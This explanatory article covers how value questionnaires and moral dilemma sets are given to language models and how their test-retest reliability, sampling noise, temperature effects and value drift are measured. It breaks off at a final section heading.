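# Test-retest reliability of value questionnaires and moral dilemma sets given to language models

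## The questionnaires and dilemma sets, and how a language model answers them

Test-retest reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated on a respondent who has not changed. Psychologists check it for questionnaires about human values because a score that varies from week to week on its own can't reliably show whether a person's values have changed. Since about 2022, researchers have been giving the same questionnaires, along with sets of moral dilemmas, to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and treating the answers as the model's values. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) review this work in *Large language model psychometrics*. They use words like "values" for regular patterns in what a model writes and make no claim about an inner life behind them.

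In this kind of research, an instrument consists of the questions, the prompt, the answer format, the model's settings and the scoring rule, since changing any of these can change the score. Each question or dilemma is called an item, and each version of an item, with a specific wording and order of options, is called a form.

### The questionnaires

The theory of values that researchers apply most often to language models comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) treats values as broad goals and arranges them in a circle. Neighbouring values are compatible, because one action can serve both (seeking novelty and thinking for oneself, for example), while values on opposite sides conflict. The original theory divides the circle into ten values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement,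 power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Later research showed that people reliably distinguish about nineteen, so the newer version divides the circle more finely.

Respondents to Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire read short descriptions of people and rate how much each person resembles them, on a labelled scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". Each description represents a value, which respondents don't have to name. A description of somebody who cares about having a good time represents hedonism, and one of somebody who is anxious never to annoy anyone represents conformity. The questionnaire has versions with 21, 40 and 57 items.

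Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, gave the 57-item version to GPT-4, Gemini Pro and four open models, all of which newer models have since replaced. They coded the answers 1 to 6 and averaged the three items for each of the nineteen values. Then they subtracted the average of all 57 answers, which value researchers call centring. If a model answers 6, 5 and 6 to the three items on caring for people close to it, and its answers average 4.2 overall, its raw score of 5.67 becomes 1.47. Centring corrects for a tendency to rate everything high. It also makes the scores depend on each other, because the nineteen centred scores must add up to zero. If a model starts rating ambition higher, its other centred scores all fall slightly, even though its answers to those items haven't changed.

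Moral foundations theory divides moral concern into Harm/Care, Fairness/Reciprocity, In-group/Loyalty, Authority/Respect and Purity/Sanctity. The *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* of Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2008) has 30 scored items, six for each foundation, and two attention checks, one of which is about whether someone was good at math. In the first half, respondents rate how relevant a consideration is to their judgments of right and wrong, for example whether someone was cruel. In the second half, they rate their agreement with statements, for example that chastity is an important virtue. Both scales run from 0 to 5. People who score it by hand add up the six answers for each foundation, for a total between 0 and 30. Politically moderate Americans average 20.2 on Harm/Care and 12.6 on Purity/Sanctity. A successor has 36 items, cut from 50 after its developers tried it on 3,902 people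 in 19 nations, according to PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024).

Opinion surveys are longer and more varied. The World Values Survey questionnaire for 2017 to 2021 fills 27 pages. Respondents rate the importance of family or work on a four-point scale, pick up to five qualities that children should learn from a list of eleven, and rate their satisfaction with life on a ten-point scale. Researchers compare answers item by item or combine some of them into broad dimensions, such as traditional against secular values, rather than calculating an overall total. Interviewers must read the questions word for word and in order, and they record refusals under a separate code. On one item, respondents rate whether violence against other people is justifiable, from 1 (never) to 10. In the American data that IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024) lists, 52.6% of 2,596 people chose "never"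 and 28 gave no answer.

The Political Compass Test is an online quiz of 62 political statements. A typical statement is that globalisation should serve people before corporations. Respondents choose from four answers, ranging from strong disagreement to strong agreement, with no neutral option. The site converts the answers into a point on two axes, economic (left to right) and social (authoritarian to libertarian). Several studies from 2023 and 2024 placed the major chatbots of the day in the left-libertarian quadrant, though Ye and colleagues note that other researchers dispute the method.

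### The dilemma sets

A dilemma describes a situation and asks the respondent to choose an action. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) preferred dilemmas to questionnaires, partly because questions about one's own traits or principles presume a respondent with agency, and because users bring such situations to chatbots for advice. Their MoralChoice set has 1,367 scenarios with two possible actions each. In the 687 easy scenarios, one action is clearly better, as when a driver can either slow down for a pedestrian or run the pedestrian over. The other 680 are hard, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother who wants to die. Language models drafted most of the scenarios, and the researchers filtered them by hand. Three human annotators per easy scenario also judged whether one action was clearly preferable.

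The MoralChoice score is the share of a model's answers that favour a given action, averaged over six versions of each question (three wordings, each with the two actions in either order). Scherrer and colleagues collected ten answers to each version for the hard scenarios and five for the easy ones, or about 61,000 answers per model.

In a sacrificial dilemma, the respondent decides whether to sacrifice one person to save several. In the trolley problem, for example, pulling a lever diverts a runaway tram from five people onto one. There is no standard list of these dilemmas, and researchers write anything from a handful of cases to thousands of variants. The usual score is the share of cases in which the respondent accepts the sacrifice.

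In posts on the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", people describe their own quarrels, often at length and from their own side, and ask strangers who was in the wrong. A model picks one of the forum's verdicts (the author is at fault, the other party is, both are, or nobody is), and researchers can compare its verdict with the readers'. This set, too, has no fixed number of posts.

### One item, from prompt to score

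Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, gave the whole *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* to 15 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4. For items such as whether someone showed a lack of loyalty, they asked how relevant the consideration is to deciding what is right or wrong, then gave the item and the meaning of each number from 0 to 5. The prompt ended with an instruction to begin the response with the number and give the reasoning afterwards. In their main experiment, the prompt began with a persona framing, an instruction to answer as a described character, but they also ran the items without one. They sent each item separately so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. Rozen and colleagues instead sent all 57 of their items together, with an instruction not to elaborate.

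A language model works through text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given everything so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After the prompt just described, most of the probability should sit on the digits 0 to 5. Before picking, the software reshapes the probabilities with a setting called temperature, *T*. If *z*ₙ is the model's raw score for the digit *n*, the probability of that digit among the six is

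*p*ₙ = exp(*z*ₙ / *T*) / [exp(*z*₀ / *T*) + exp(*z*₁ / *T*) + … + exp(*z*₅ / *T*)]

Low temperatures exaggerate the lead of the likeliest digit. Here is what happens to an invented model that, at temperature 1, gives 10% to a rating of 2, 60% to 3 and 30% to 4:

| Temperature | Rating 2 | Rating 3 | Rating 4 | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 60% | 30% | 3.20 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 78% | 20% | 3.17 |
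| 0.1 | almost 0% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 3.00 |

At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token. Costa and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1, Scherrer and colleagues used 1, and Rozen and colleagues ran everything at both 0 and 0.7.

Changing the temperature shifts the mean in the table by a fifth of a point even though the model stays the same, which is one reason to count temperature as part of the instrument. Temperature also affects how a real change in the model would show up in its answers. Suppose further training moved this model from 60% probability on 3 and 30% on 4 to 50% and 40%. At temperature 0 the answer would still be 3. If training then moved it to 40% and 50%, the answer at temperature 0 would change from 3 to 4, while the mean at temperature 1 would have risen only from the original 3.2 to 3.4.

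A program must turn the model's reply into a number, a step called parsing. Costa and colleagues took the integer at the start of the reply. If there was none, they asked again and then accepted a rating from later in the text. If a model still gave no rating for an item under a given persona, they dropped that persona from the model's results. MoralChoice replies are harder to parse because they may give a letter or repeat the action in words, so Scherrer and colleagues ran them through a series of matching rules.

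Models sometimes refuse to answer, typically with a remark that a language model cannot take moral positions. Scherrer and colleagues added a line telling models not to reply like that, and found that this was enough to get answers. They excluded the remaining invalid replies and entered 0.5 where a form had produced no valid answer at all. As a result, when scores from two dates are compared, a model that has begun to refuse a dilemma gets the same score as one whose answers are divided evenly between the options. The World Values Survey avoids this problem by giving refusals a separate code.

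After parsing the answers, researchers average them, first over the repeated answers to each item and then over the items of each foundation. Costa and colleagues gave 15 models no persona and collected ten answers per item. The models averaged 4.41 out of 5 on Fairness/Reciprocity, 2.53 on In-group/Loyalty and 1.95 on Purity/Sanctity. Purity/Sanctity scores ranged from 0.83 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to 3.52 for GPT-4.1 Nano.

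### Sampling answers or reading the probabilities

The procedure so far, called sampling, is to ask the model the same question several times and count its answers. It works with any model, but the result has sampling noise, the variation between answers to an identical prompt that comes from the random choice of words. For the invented model at temperature 1, the average of ten answers will typically differ from the true mean of 3.2 by about 0.2.

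Some providers also report the probability of each answer digit. A researcher can then multiply each digit by its probability and add the results to get an average score, such as 3.2, from a single request with no sampling noise. Costa and colleagues did this for five OpenAI models. For the smallest model, they also drew 50 answers per question at three temperatures, and the two methods agreed well. Reading the probabilities directly also eliminated almost all parsing failures.

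Many providers don't release token probabilities. OpenAI's interface returned only the twenty most likely tokens, so Costa and colleagues had to fill in a small value for any digit missing from the list, which had a negligible effect on their results. The formula above can also hide refusals, because it scales the probabilities of the six digits to total 100%. If a model puts 70% of its probability on a word that begins a refusal, the formula scales the remaining 30% up to 100%, and the refusal doesn't appear in the data.

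Many current models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can often choose how much. The probability of a 3 then depends on that reasoning, which differs from run to run. No single set of probabilities after the prompt gives the answer, so the researcher has to let the model finish many times and count the ratings. The order of rating and explanation also matters. In the prompt that Costa and colleagues used, the explanation follows the rating and cannot influence it. A prompt that asks for the explanation first allows that influence, which makes it a different instrument even though the question is the same.

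### Why anyone asks again

A single test result describes one model on one day, and models change. Companies replace the model behind a product's name. Developers fine-tune models, which means training them further on a smaller, chosen set of examples to change how they behave. Many assistants now have a memory, meaning that the software inserts notes from earlier conversations into new ones. Any of these could cause value drift, a change over time in what a model favours, and the studies that Ye and colleagues review found different value profiles in successive versions of models.

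The obvious way to detect drift is to give a model the same set of items at intervals and compare its answers with the first reading. Social scientists already do something like this with whole countries. The Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey (WVS)* page describes waves of surveys, conducted since 1981 in over 120 countries, to monitor changes in values. Repeating a survey with a language model costs very little, since asking thirty items ten times each takes only 300 short requests. Costa and colleagues suggest using a fixed questionnaire and a fixed set of personas to track how different training interventions affect a model.

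Suppose a company gives its chatbot the loyalty item in March and gets a 3, then repeats it in June and gets a 4. The model may have changed, because its provider may have put a new version behind the old name. Scherrer and colleagues worried that this could happen even during a single survey, so they logged the time of their queries. The form may also have changed. If an engineer edited the instructions in May, or listed the scale from 5 down to 0, the same model may have reacted to the new text. The difference could also be chance. With the invented probabilities above and a temperature of 1, two single answers from an unchanged model differ 54% of the time. At a temperature of 0.1 they would differ about twice in a thousand, which nearly rules out chance, but the company still would not know whether the model or the form had changed.

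## What reliability means when the respondent is a language model

Psychologists have a simple mathematical account of measurement error, called classical test theory, that helps with the case of a 3 in March and a 4 in June. It treats every observed score *X* as the sum of a true score *T* and an error *E*:

*X* = *T* + *E*

In classical test theory, a respondent's true score is the average they would get if they repeated the same test endlessly and no repetition influenced the next. The error is the difference between that average and the score on one occasion. The theory assumes that errors are random, so the error on one occasion is unrelated to the true score or to the error on any other occasion. If the wording of a questionnaire raises a model's score by half a point every time, that half point is part of the true score. Whether the true score reflects the model's values is a separate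 question of validity.

When a group of respondents takes a test, their scores differ partly because their true scores differ and partly because of error. Reliability is the share of the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) that comes from true scores:

reliability = variance of *T* / (variance of *T* + variance of *E*)

Researchers can't observe *T* or *E* directly, but they can estimate the share by testing the group twice. The true scores carry over to the second test, while the errors don't. If the errors are equally large both times, the correlation between the two sets of scores equals the reliability. A correlation, written *r*, is 1 when the second set of scores lines up perfectly with the first and 0 when the first set doesn't help predict the second.

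The standard error of measurement is the typical size of the error in one score, or more exactly the standard deviation of *E* (the square root of its variance). Researchers calculate it from the spread of the observed scores:

standard error of measurement = standard deviation of *X* × √(1 − reliability)

Reliability has no units, but the standard error is in points on the scale. If the standard error is 0.25 points and the errors are normally distributed, about 95% of scores fall within half a point of the true score.

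### The same error with two different coefficients

Suppose researchers give a questionnaire to twenty different models. The models' true scores on some value have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.25. They then give the same questionnaire to successive versions of one model, which are much more alike, so their true scores have a standard deviation of only 0.1.

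| | Twenty different models | Successive versions of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of true scores | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Standard error of measurement | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Reliability | 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.0625) = 0.80 | 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0625) = 0.14 |

The questionnaire is equally precise in both columns. The coefficient falls from 0.80 to 0.14 only because the respondents in the right-hand column differ less from one another.

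The right-hand column usually applies to anyone looking for drift. A reliability of 0.80, calculated by comparing different companies' models, would make the questionnaire look better for this purpose than it is. But a reliability of 0.14 would be a poor reason to reject it, because a sudden two-point change in a model's score would still stand out. The standard error in scale points is more useful for judging drift. If it is 0.25, a change of 0.1 is too small to detect with one pair of readings, and the exact threshold also has to allow for error in both readings.

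### Repeating the test, changing the form and comparing the items

Researchers measure test-retest reliability by giving the same instrument twice and checking how closely the scores agree. For parallel-forms reliability, they compare scores from two forms meant to ask the same thing, such as two wordings of each item.

Internal consistency needs only one sitting. It is the extent to which items that are supposed to measure the same thing go together, so that respondents who score high on one also score high on the others. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. When all the items vary equally, it depends only on the number of items, *k*, and the average correlation between them, *r̄*:

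α = *k* *r̄* / [1 + (*k* − 1) *r̄*]

Six items with an average correlation of 0.3 have an alpha of 0.72, but two such items have an alpha of 0.46 because errors cancel out less over fewer answers. One of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire's co-authors raised this point on the website The Righteous Mind (2016), in reply to a study that had measured each foundation with two items and political ideology with 23. He argued that this difference in scale length would make moral foundations look less stable than ideology even if they weren't.

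Many value scales are short, and their alphas are modest. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* reports alphas from 0.47 to 0.81, averaging 0.69, for the nineteen values of the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire. *The role of moral reasoning & personality in explaining lyrical preferences* reports alphas from 0.59 to 0.71 for a 20-item version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has four items per foundation.

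Ye and colleagues found that when language models take multiple-choice personality tests, alphas above 0.8 are common but parallel-forms reliability is often low. A test can have both if a new wording raises all the answers together, because the items still agree with each other but the score changes.

Alpha also requires a group of respondents who differ, and a single model is only one respondent. Many researchers get around this by giving the model a range of personas or prompts and treating the results as a population. The coefficient then depends on which personas they choose. Personas with very different values will produce a higher reliability than personas with similar values, even if the error is the same size.

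In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) asks for evidence of all these kinds of reliability before researchers describe a model in psychological terms. A score may stay stable when a question is repeated but change when it is reworded. Generalizability theory, an extension of the classical account, estimates these different sources of error separately.

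### Averages, rank orders and profiles

Stability also has several meanings. Suppose three models score 3.0, 3.5 and 4.0 on security in March, and 3.5, 4.0 and 4.5 in June. The correlation between the March and June scores is 1, although every score rose by half a point. If the June scores were 4.0, 3.5 and 3.0 instead, the average would still be 3.5, but the correlation would be −1.

A correlation like this reflects rank-order stability, which Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) illustrate in *Stick to your Role!* by asking whether Jack always values tradition more than Jane does. They contrast it with ipsative stability, which concerns one respondent's own ranking of values, such as whether Jack always values tradition more than benevolence.

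Ipsative stability can be calculated for a single model, which makes it attractive for tracking one product over time, but it can also miss drift. Suppose the middle model from the example scored 5.0 on benevolence and 2.5 on tradition in both months. Its security score rose from 3.5 to 4.0 but still ranks between the other two, so the ranking is unchanged. Detecting the rise requires comparing the scores themselves.

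### A respondent that starts afresh every time

Retesting people is awkward because they remember. As *Exploring the Construct of Relational Values* points out, the first test can serve as practice for the second, and participants may recall what they answered. Researchers therefore leave a gap, but the longer it is, the more time people have to change. (Memory doesn't always dominate. In that study, groups retested after two hours, five days and three months all had correlations above 0.7, and the three-month group had the highest.)

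A language model in a new conversation, with any memory feature switched off, has no record of the first test, so it can't get bored by the repetition or try to match its earlier answers. Researchers can also run many copies at once. This lets them come close to the endless repetition used to define the true score, which is only a thought experiment for human respondents.

Take the model from the previous section that gives 10% to a rating of 2, 60% to 3 and 30% to 4. Single answers have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, and averaging *n* answers divides this by √*n*. If twenty models all have this much sampling noise, and their true scores again have a standard deviation of 0.5, the reliability of the item depends heavily on how often each model answers it:

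| Answers per model | Standard error of the average | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.999 |

The last figure is correct, but it covers only the randomness in the model's choice of words. If rewording the item typically shifted each model's score by 0.25 points, up for some models and down for others, the reliability across wordings couldn't rise above 0.80, even if the original wording were repeated a thousand times.

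Test-retest reliability depends on what counts as an occasion. For people, an occasion is normally a sitting on a particular day. For a model, it could be another request a second later, a request next month, a new wording or a new conversation. Kovač and colleagues replaced the psychologist's two points in time with two conversations on different topics. Each choice lets different things vary, which changes what counts as measurement error. In a study of drift between March and June, for example, the retest should vary everything other than drift that could differ between those months.

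Providers can silently update commercial models between tests, which mixes drift in the model with measurement error. Lin notes that classical methods don't deal with such updates. Researchers can rule out updates by downloading a model and keeping its files, but not if they use it through a company's website.

If five models each answer 200 times, the data set has 1,000 rows but only five respondents. The extra rows help estimate those five models' scores more precisely, but they provide no information about any other model. Lin lists counting such rows as independent, known as pseudoreplication, among the common failures in this field.

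### Perfect agreement that means nothing

Suppose a model always picks the first option. A researcher gives it 100 dilemmas, shuffling the order of the two actions once and then keeping it fixed. The sacrifice comes first in 52 of them, so the model accepts it in 52% of cases. When the researcher repeats the test the next day, the model gives the same answers, so the flip rate, the share of items on which the verdict changes, is zero.

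Because the model always picks the first option, its score of 52% depends only on how the options were shuffled, even though it looks like a balanced moral outlook. Further training could change how the model writes about killing and saving people, but the score would stay at 52% as long as the model kept picking the first option. In classical test theory, this habit is part of the true score because it repeats every time, so the error is zero.

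The researcher could expose the habit by reversing the order of the options, which would flip every verdict. But the total would only go from 52% to 48%, so someone who compared only total scores might conclude that the two forms agreed well.

Agreement between runs is also easy to misread at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most likely token. Suppose a model gives "accept" a probability of 51% in each of 100 dilemmas. At temperature 0 it accepts the sacrifice in all 100 every time it is tested, and gets the same score as a model that gives "accept" 99%. As with the single rating in the previous section, a small update could then change the score a lot. If the first model's probability fell to 49% in every dilemma, its score would drop from 100% to 0%.

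Temperature 0 removes sampling noise from the answers, but the model can still be almost evenly divided between them. In that case, a slight rewording could change all the verdicts as easily as a model update could. To see how close the choice is, a researcher has to sample repeatedly at a higher temperature or read the probabilities the model assigns to each answer. Ye and colleagues recommend considering both temperature 0 and higher temperatures, since fixed answers are easier to reproduce but may hide the range of answers a model would give.

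### How well people agree with themselves

People are not very consistent on these instruments either. *Development and Validation of the Values Internalization Scale* cites an average retest correlation of 0.64 for Schwartz's ten basic values and 0.65 for the values in the Schwartz Value Survey, another of his questionnaires. For the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, quote two sets of figures, one from the team that developed it and a lower one from Curry and colleagues:

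| Foundation | Developers | Curry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Fairness | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Loyalty | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Authority | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Purity | 0.82 | 0.75 |

Psychologists often treat 0.70 as adequate, though Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong stress that this is only a convention.

They also ran their own retest with sacrificial dilemmas. In six stories, a character could sacrifice one person to save five others, and 288 people rated whether the character should do so, from 1 (definitely) to 7 (definitely not). The participants rated the same stories again six to eight days later, with the characters' names changed to make the stories harder to recognise. The correlations between the two ratings ranged from 0.55 to 0.74 and averaged 0.66, the same figure that Helzer and colleagues had found earlier with five dilemmas.

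On average, 49% of people changed their rating of a given dilemma, and 14% crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. Few of these seem to be considered changes of mind, since only about a sixth came from people who said they had changed their mind after thinking about or discussing the stories. People who changed a rating in the second week were also more likely to change again in the third, as one would expect if they were wavering.

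In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren (2020) found that responses to the dilemmas were about as stable as responses to the items of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, although the dilemmas may seem unusually hard to answer consistently because they set one moral concern against another.

Real data from two of the six dilemmas show how the coefficient depends on the respondents. In one, a surgeon could kill a patient and use the organs to save five others. Only 30% of people changed their rating, the lowest share for any of the dilemmas, but the correlation was a below-average 0.61. In the other, a bystander could push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway railroad car. In that case, 48% changed their rating and the correlation was 0.72. The published sizes of the changes imply a standard error of measurement of about one point on the seven-point scale for both dilemmas.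 People probably differed less in their views on the surgeon, which leaves less true variance and lowers the coefficient.

Retests of people over several years can give correlations similar to those from one-week retests. Kovač and colleagues quote two studies of human values, one that followed ten-year-olds for two years and one that followed twenty-year-olds for eight. The rank-order correlations were 0.57 for the younger group and 0.66 for the older, and the ipsative correlations were 0.66 and 0.59. Since a correlation of 0.66 can occur after either one week or eight years, much of the disagreement after a week is probably measurement error. The comparison is loose because the studies used different people and different instruments.

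The 14% is the easiest of these figures to compare with a model's, because the share of verdicts that are reversed doesn't depend on how much respondents differ from each other. It still depends on the dilemma, and ranged from 8% to 20% across the six.

### People and models on the same personality scales

In *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave people and models the same personality tests. The same statistical issues apply to tests of values. Sixty people took Chinese versions of the Big Five Inventory and the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, along with reworded versions of both, and repeated them all two weeks later. The correlations ranged from 0.72 to 0.93. Four models, since replaced by newer ones, took each test 100 times. For the models, the researchers reported the variance of the scores instead of a correlation.

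They concluded that the models were much less stable than the people, whose individual variance they described as close to zero. The data don't support this. A correlation of 0.90 implies a standard error of about a third of the standard deviation among people, well above zero. A correlation also can't be compared directly with a variance, because the correlation has no units and rises with the differences between people, while the variance is in squared points and is calculated for one model at a time.

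Both can be converted to scale points. Each Big Five trait has twelve items, rated from 1 to 5 and added up, so dividing the square root of the variance by twelve gives the standard error for the average item. For people, the calculation also requires the spread of their scores. The last row of the table assumes a standard deviation of 0.6 points, which is plausible but does not come from the study.

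| Respondent | Standard error on the original Big Five test, lowest and highest trait |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.10 to 0.19 |
| DeepSeek | 0.11 to 0.20 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 0.19 to 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 to 0.29 |
| People (assumed spread of 0.6) | 0.19 to 0.29 |

By this measure, the two large models' answers were at least as stable across repeated tests as the people's, and the two small models' answers were about as stable.

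The coefficient can also be calculated for the four models by treating them as a group of respondents. For agreeableness it is about 0.95, compared with 0.76 for the people, because the models' average scores were far apart, at about 3.2, 3.4, 4.8 and 4.8 on the five-point scale. Four models are far too few for a solid estimate, but the result shows that the choice of statistic can reverse the conclusion.

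Even if the two errors were expressed in the same units, they would have different causes. The people had two weeks of ordinary life between tests, and their moods could change in that time, whereas the models started fresh each time. Wang and colleagues also report fixing the random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. That should have made the repeated answers nearly identical, so it isn't clear why they varied.

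Kovač and colleagues made a similarly mismatched comparison, between people growing up and models changing conversation topic, but drew a more cautious conclusion. Because growing up is a harder test of stability, they argued that the comparison could show that a model is less stable than people, but not that it is equally stable.

Wang and colleagues' results also show that changing the form of a questionnaire can shift scores much more than repeating the same form does. One of their variants turned the statements into sentences with a gap, which respondents filled with a word from "never" to "always". GPT-4o's average conscientiousness score fell from 4.59 to 4.06, more than five times its standard error on the original form. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 2.96 to 3.82. The two forms weren't strictly parallel, because the variant changed the answer scale as well as the wording. Still, a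 company that switched forms between March and June could easily have mistaken the difference for drift.

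## Asking the same question again, minutes or weeks later

Even when the wording, options and settings stay the same, an answer can change because of chance, the computers that run the model, or a change in the model itself. Repeating a prompt within minutes shows how much answers vary because of chance and the computers. After weeks, answers may also differ because the provider has changed something.

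### Repeats within minutes

Take a dilemma with two possible verdicts, and a model that accepts the sacrifice with a probability of 0.8 at temperature 1. Two answers disagree if one accepts and the other rejects, which can happen in either order, so the chance of disagreement is

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32

The expected flip rate on this dilemma is therefore 32%, even though the model hasn't changed. If a model picks one of two options with probability *p*, the expected flip rate is 2*p*(1 − *p*).

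Lowering the temperature reduces disagreement between repeated answers, but much more on some items than on others. Dividing the raw scores by the temperature *T* raises the odds between two options to the power 1/*T*. Odds of 4 to 1 become 16 to 1 at a temperature of 0.5 and about a million to 1 at 0.1. At 16 to 1, two answers disagree 11% of the time. If the two options are equally likely, the answers disagree half the time at any temperature above zero.

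| Probability of the likelier verdict at temperature 1 | Disagreement at temperature 1 | Disagreement at temperature 0.1 | Normalized entropy at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.60 | 48% | 3% | 0.97 |
| 0.80 | 32% | almost 0% | 0.72 |
| 0.95 | 9.5% | almost 0% | 0.29 |
| 0.99 | 2% | almost 0% | 0.08 |

Normalized entropy summarizes how widely the answers spread. For an item with *K* options it is

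−(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + … + *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ) / log *K*

Normalized entropy is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 1 if all the options are equally likely. It also works for rating scales. The invented loyalty item from earlier, with 10%, 60% and 30% on three of the six digits, has a normalized entropy of 0.50.

Entropy can't detect drift by itself, because it doesn't depend on which answer is more likely. If further training turned a model that accepts 80% of the time into one that rejects 80% of the time, the entropy would be 0.72 before and after. Estimating entropy also takes many repeats. A model that accepts with a probability of 0.8 gives five identical answers in a row about a third of the time, and a researcher who stopped there would calculate an entropy of zero.

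Many of the flips cancel out in a total score. With 100 dilemmas like this one, about 32 verdicts change between two runs, but the share of accepted sacrifices typically changes by only about 6 percentage points. Taking the majority verdict of nine answers to each dilemma also reduces the flip rate on each one from 32% to about 4%.

### Why answers can differ at temperature zero

At temperature 0, identical prompts should get identical answers. In practice they sometimes don't, because computers round numbers as they add them. A machine that keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gets 1,000, because each 4 disappears in the rounding. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Language models add up very long lists of numbers, often at low precision, so the order of the additions slightly changes the score of each possible token.

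On a commercial service, that order can depend on other customers' requests. Servers process several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch partly determines the order in which numbers are added, as *LLM-42* (2026) explains. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) credits He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab with identifying this as a common cause of the differences users see. The same batch may give the same result every time, but a repeated request usually lands in a different batch.

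According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), these tiny differences can change the chosen token when the two highest scores are close. A model's answer to a dilemma is therefore at risk of changing if its probabilities for the two options are 51% and 49%, but should stay the same if they are 99% and 1%.

Long answers are more likely than short ones to vary between runs, because one changed token affects everything after it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Yuan and colleagues, compared 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size at temperature 0. According to the summary in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), with a common low-precision number format, accuracy on mathematics competition problems varied by up to 9 percentage points and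 answer length by up to 9,000 tokens. For models that reason before answering, the texts diverged within about the first 100 tokens on essentially every problem.

A value item that asks for the rating first, as in the prompt used by Costa and colleagues, should be much less affected, because only one token has to match. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) supports this, reporting that batch size has little effect on a model's internal activity while it reads the prompt. If the model reasons before it gives a rating, its reasoning will probably differ between two runs, and on a close dilemma the verdicts may differ too.

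Fixing the random seed doesn't solve the problem, because the seed controls only the random choice of tokens. Rounding may therefore partly explain why Wang and colleagues' models gave varying answers despite fixed seeds. Software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size does solve it. The version by He and colleagues slows the main calculations by about 20%, and its results can still differ from one type of chip to another. Researchers who run a downloaded model can install such software, while customers of a commercial service depend on what the provider uses.

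*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that rounding changes the token probabilities themselves, so it may also matter at higher temperatures. But the effect at those temperatures should be small for a value score averaged over many answers.

Messing (2026) warns in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that at temperature 0, a model that reasons at length can lock in an early choice that doesn't reflect the answers it would usually reach. A hundred identical verdicts could therefore all result from the same unrepresentative early choice.

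### Early retests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

The first longer-term retests used models that are now obsolete. Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5 the 44-item Big Five Inventory every two weeks from mid-September 2023 to late January 2024. During that time, OpenAI updated the model from its June version to its November version. The researchers found no change in the average scores on the five traits that they could attribute to the update.

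Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, found much larger changes between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They asked 1,506 multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls at a temperature of 0.1. GPT-3.5 answered nearly all of them both times, but 27% of its answers changed. GPT-4 changed mainly in how often it answered, giving an opinion on 97.6% of the questions in March and 22.1% in June, when it often replied that it had no personal opinions.

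To check how much of this was chance, Chen and colleagues also ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice. The two runs gave different answers to 2.8% of the questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls these figures the closest published counterpart of a null test, which compares two readings of the same unchanged model.

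They also make it possible to remove the noise from the 27%. Suppose a model gives one of a question's two answers with probability *p* in March and *q* in June. A March answer and a June answer then disagree with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Subtracting the average disagreement within the two versions leaves (*p* − *q*)², the squared change in the probability. For GPT-3.5, this gives 27 − 4.9, or about 22 percentage points. The result would be the same if the model had completely switched its answer on 22% of the questions and kept the same probabilities on the rest, but smaller shifts on more questions could also produce it.

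Flip rates are a poor way to detect modest drift because drift raises them above the noise by only the square of the change in probability. If a model's probability of accepting a sacrifice fell from 0.8 to 0.7 on every dilemma, its average score would drop by ten percentage points, but the flip rate would exceed the noise by only one percentage point.

The results of the fortnightly tests and the opinion questions may be compatible. They compared different pairs of versions, and trait averages can stay the same while many individual answers change. Chen and colleagues saw this on a medical exam, where GPT-3.5's accuracy differed by only 0.8 points between March and June although 27.9% of its answers had changed. GPT-3.5's average personality scores were steady over four months of fortnightly tests, but its answers to individual items could have been much less steady.

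### Asking chatbots every day for a month

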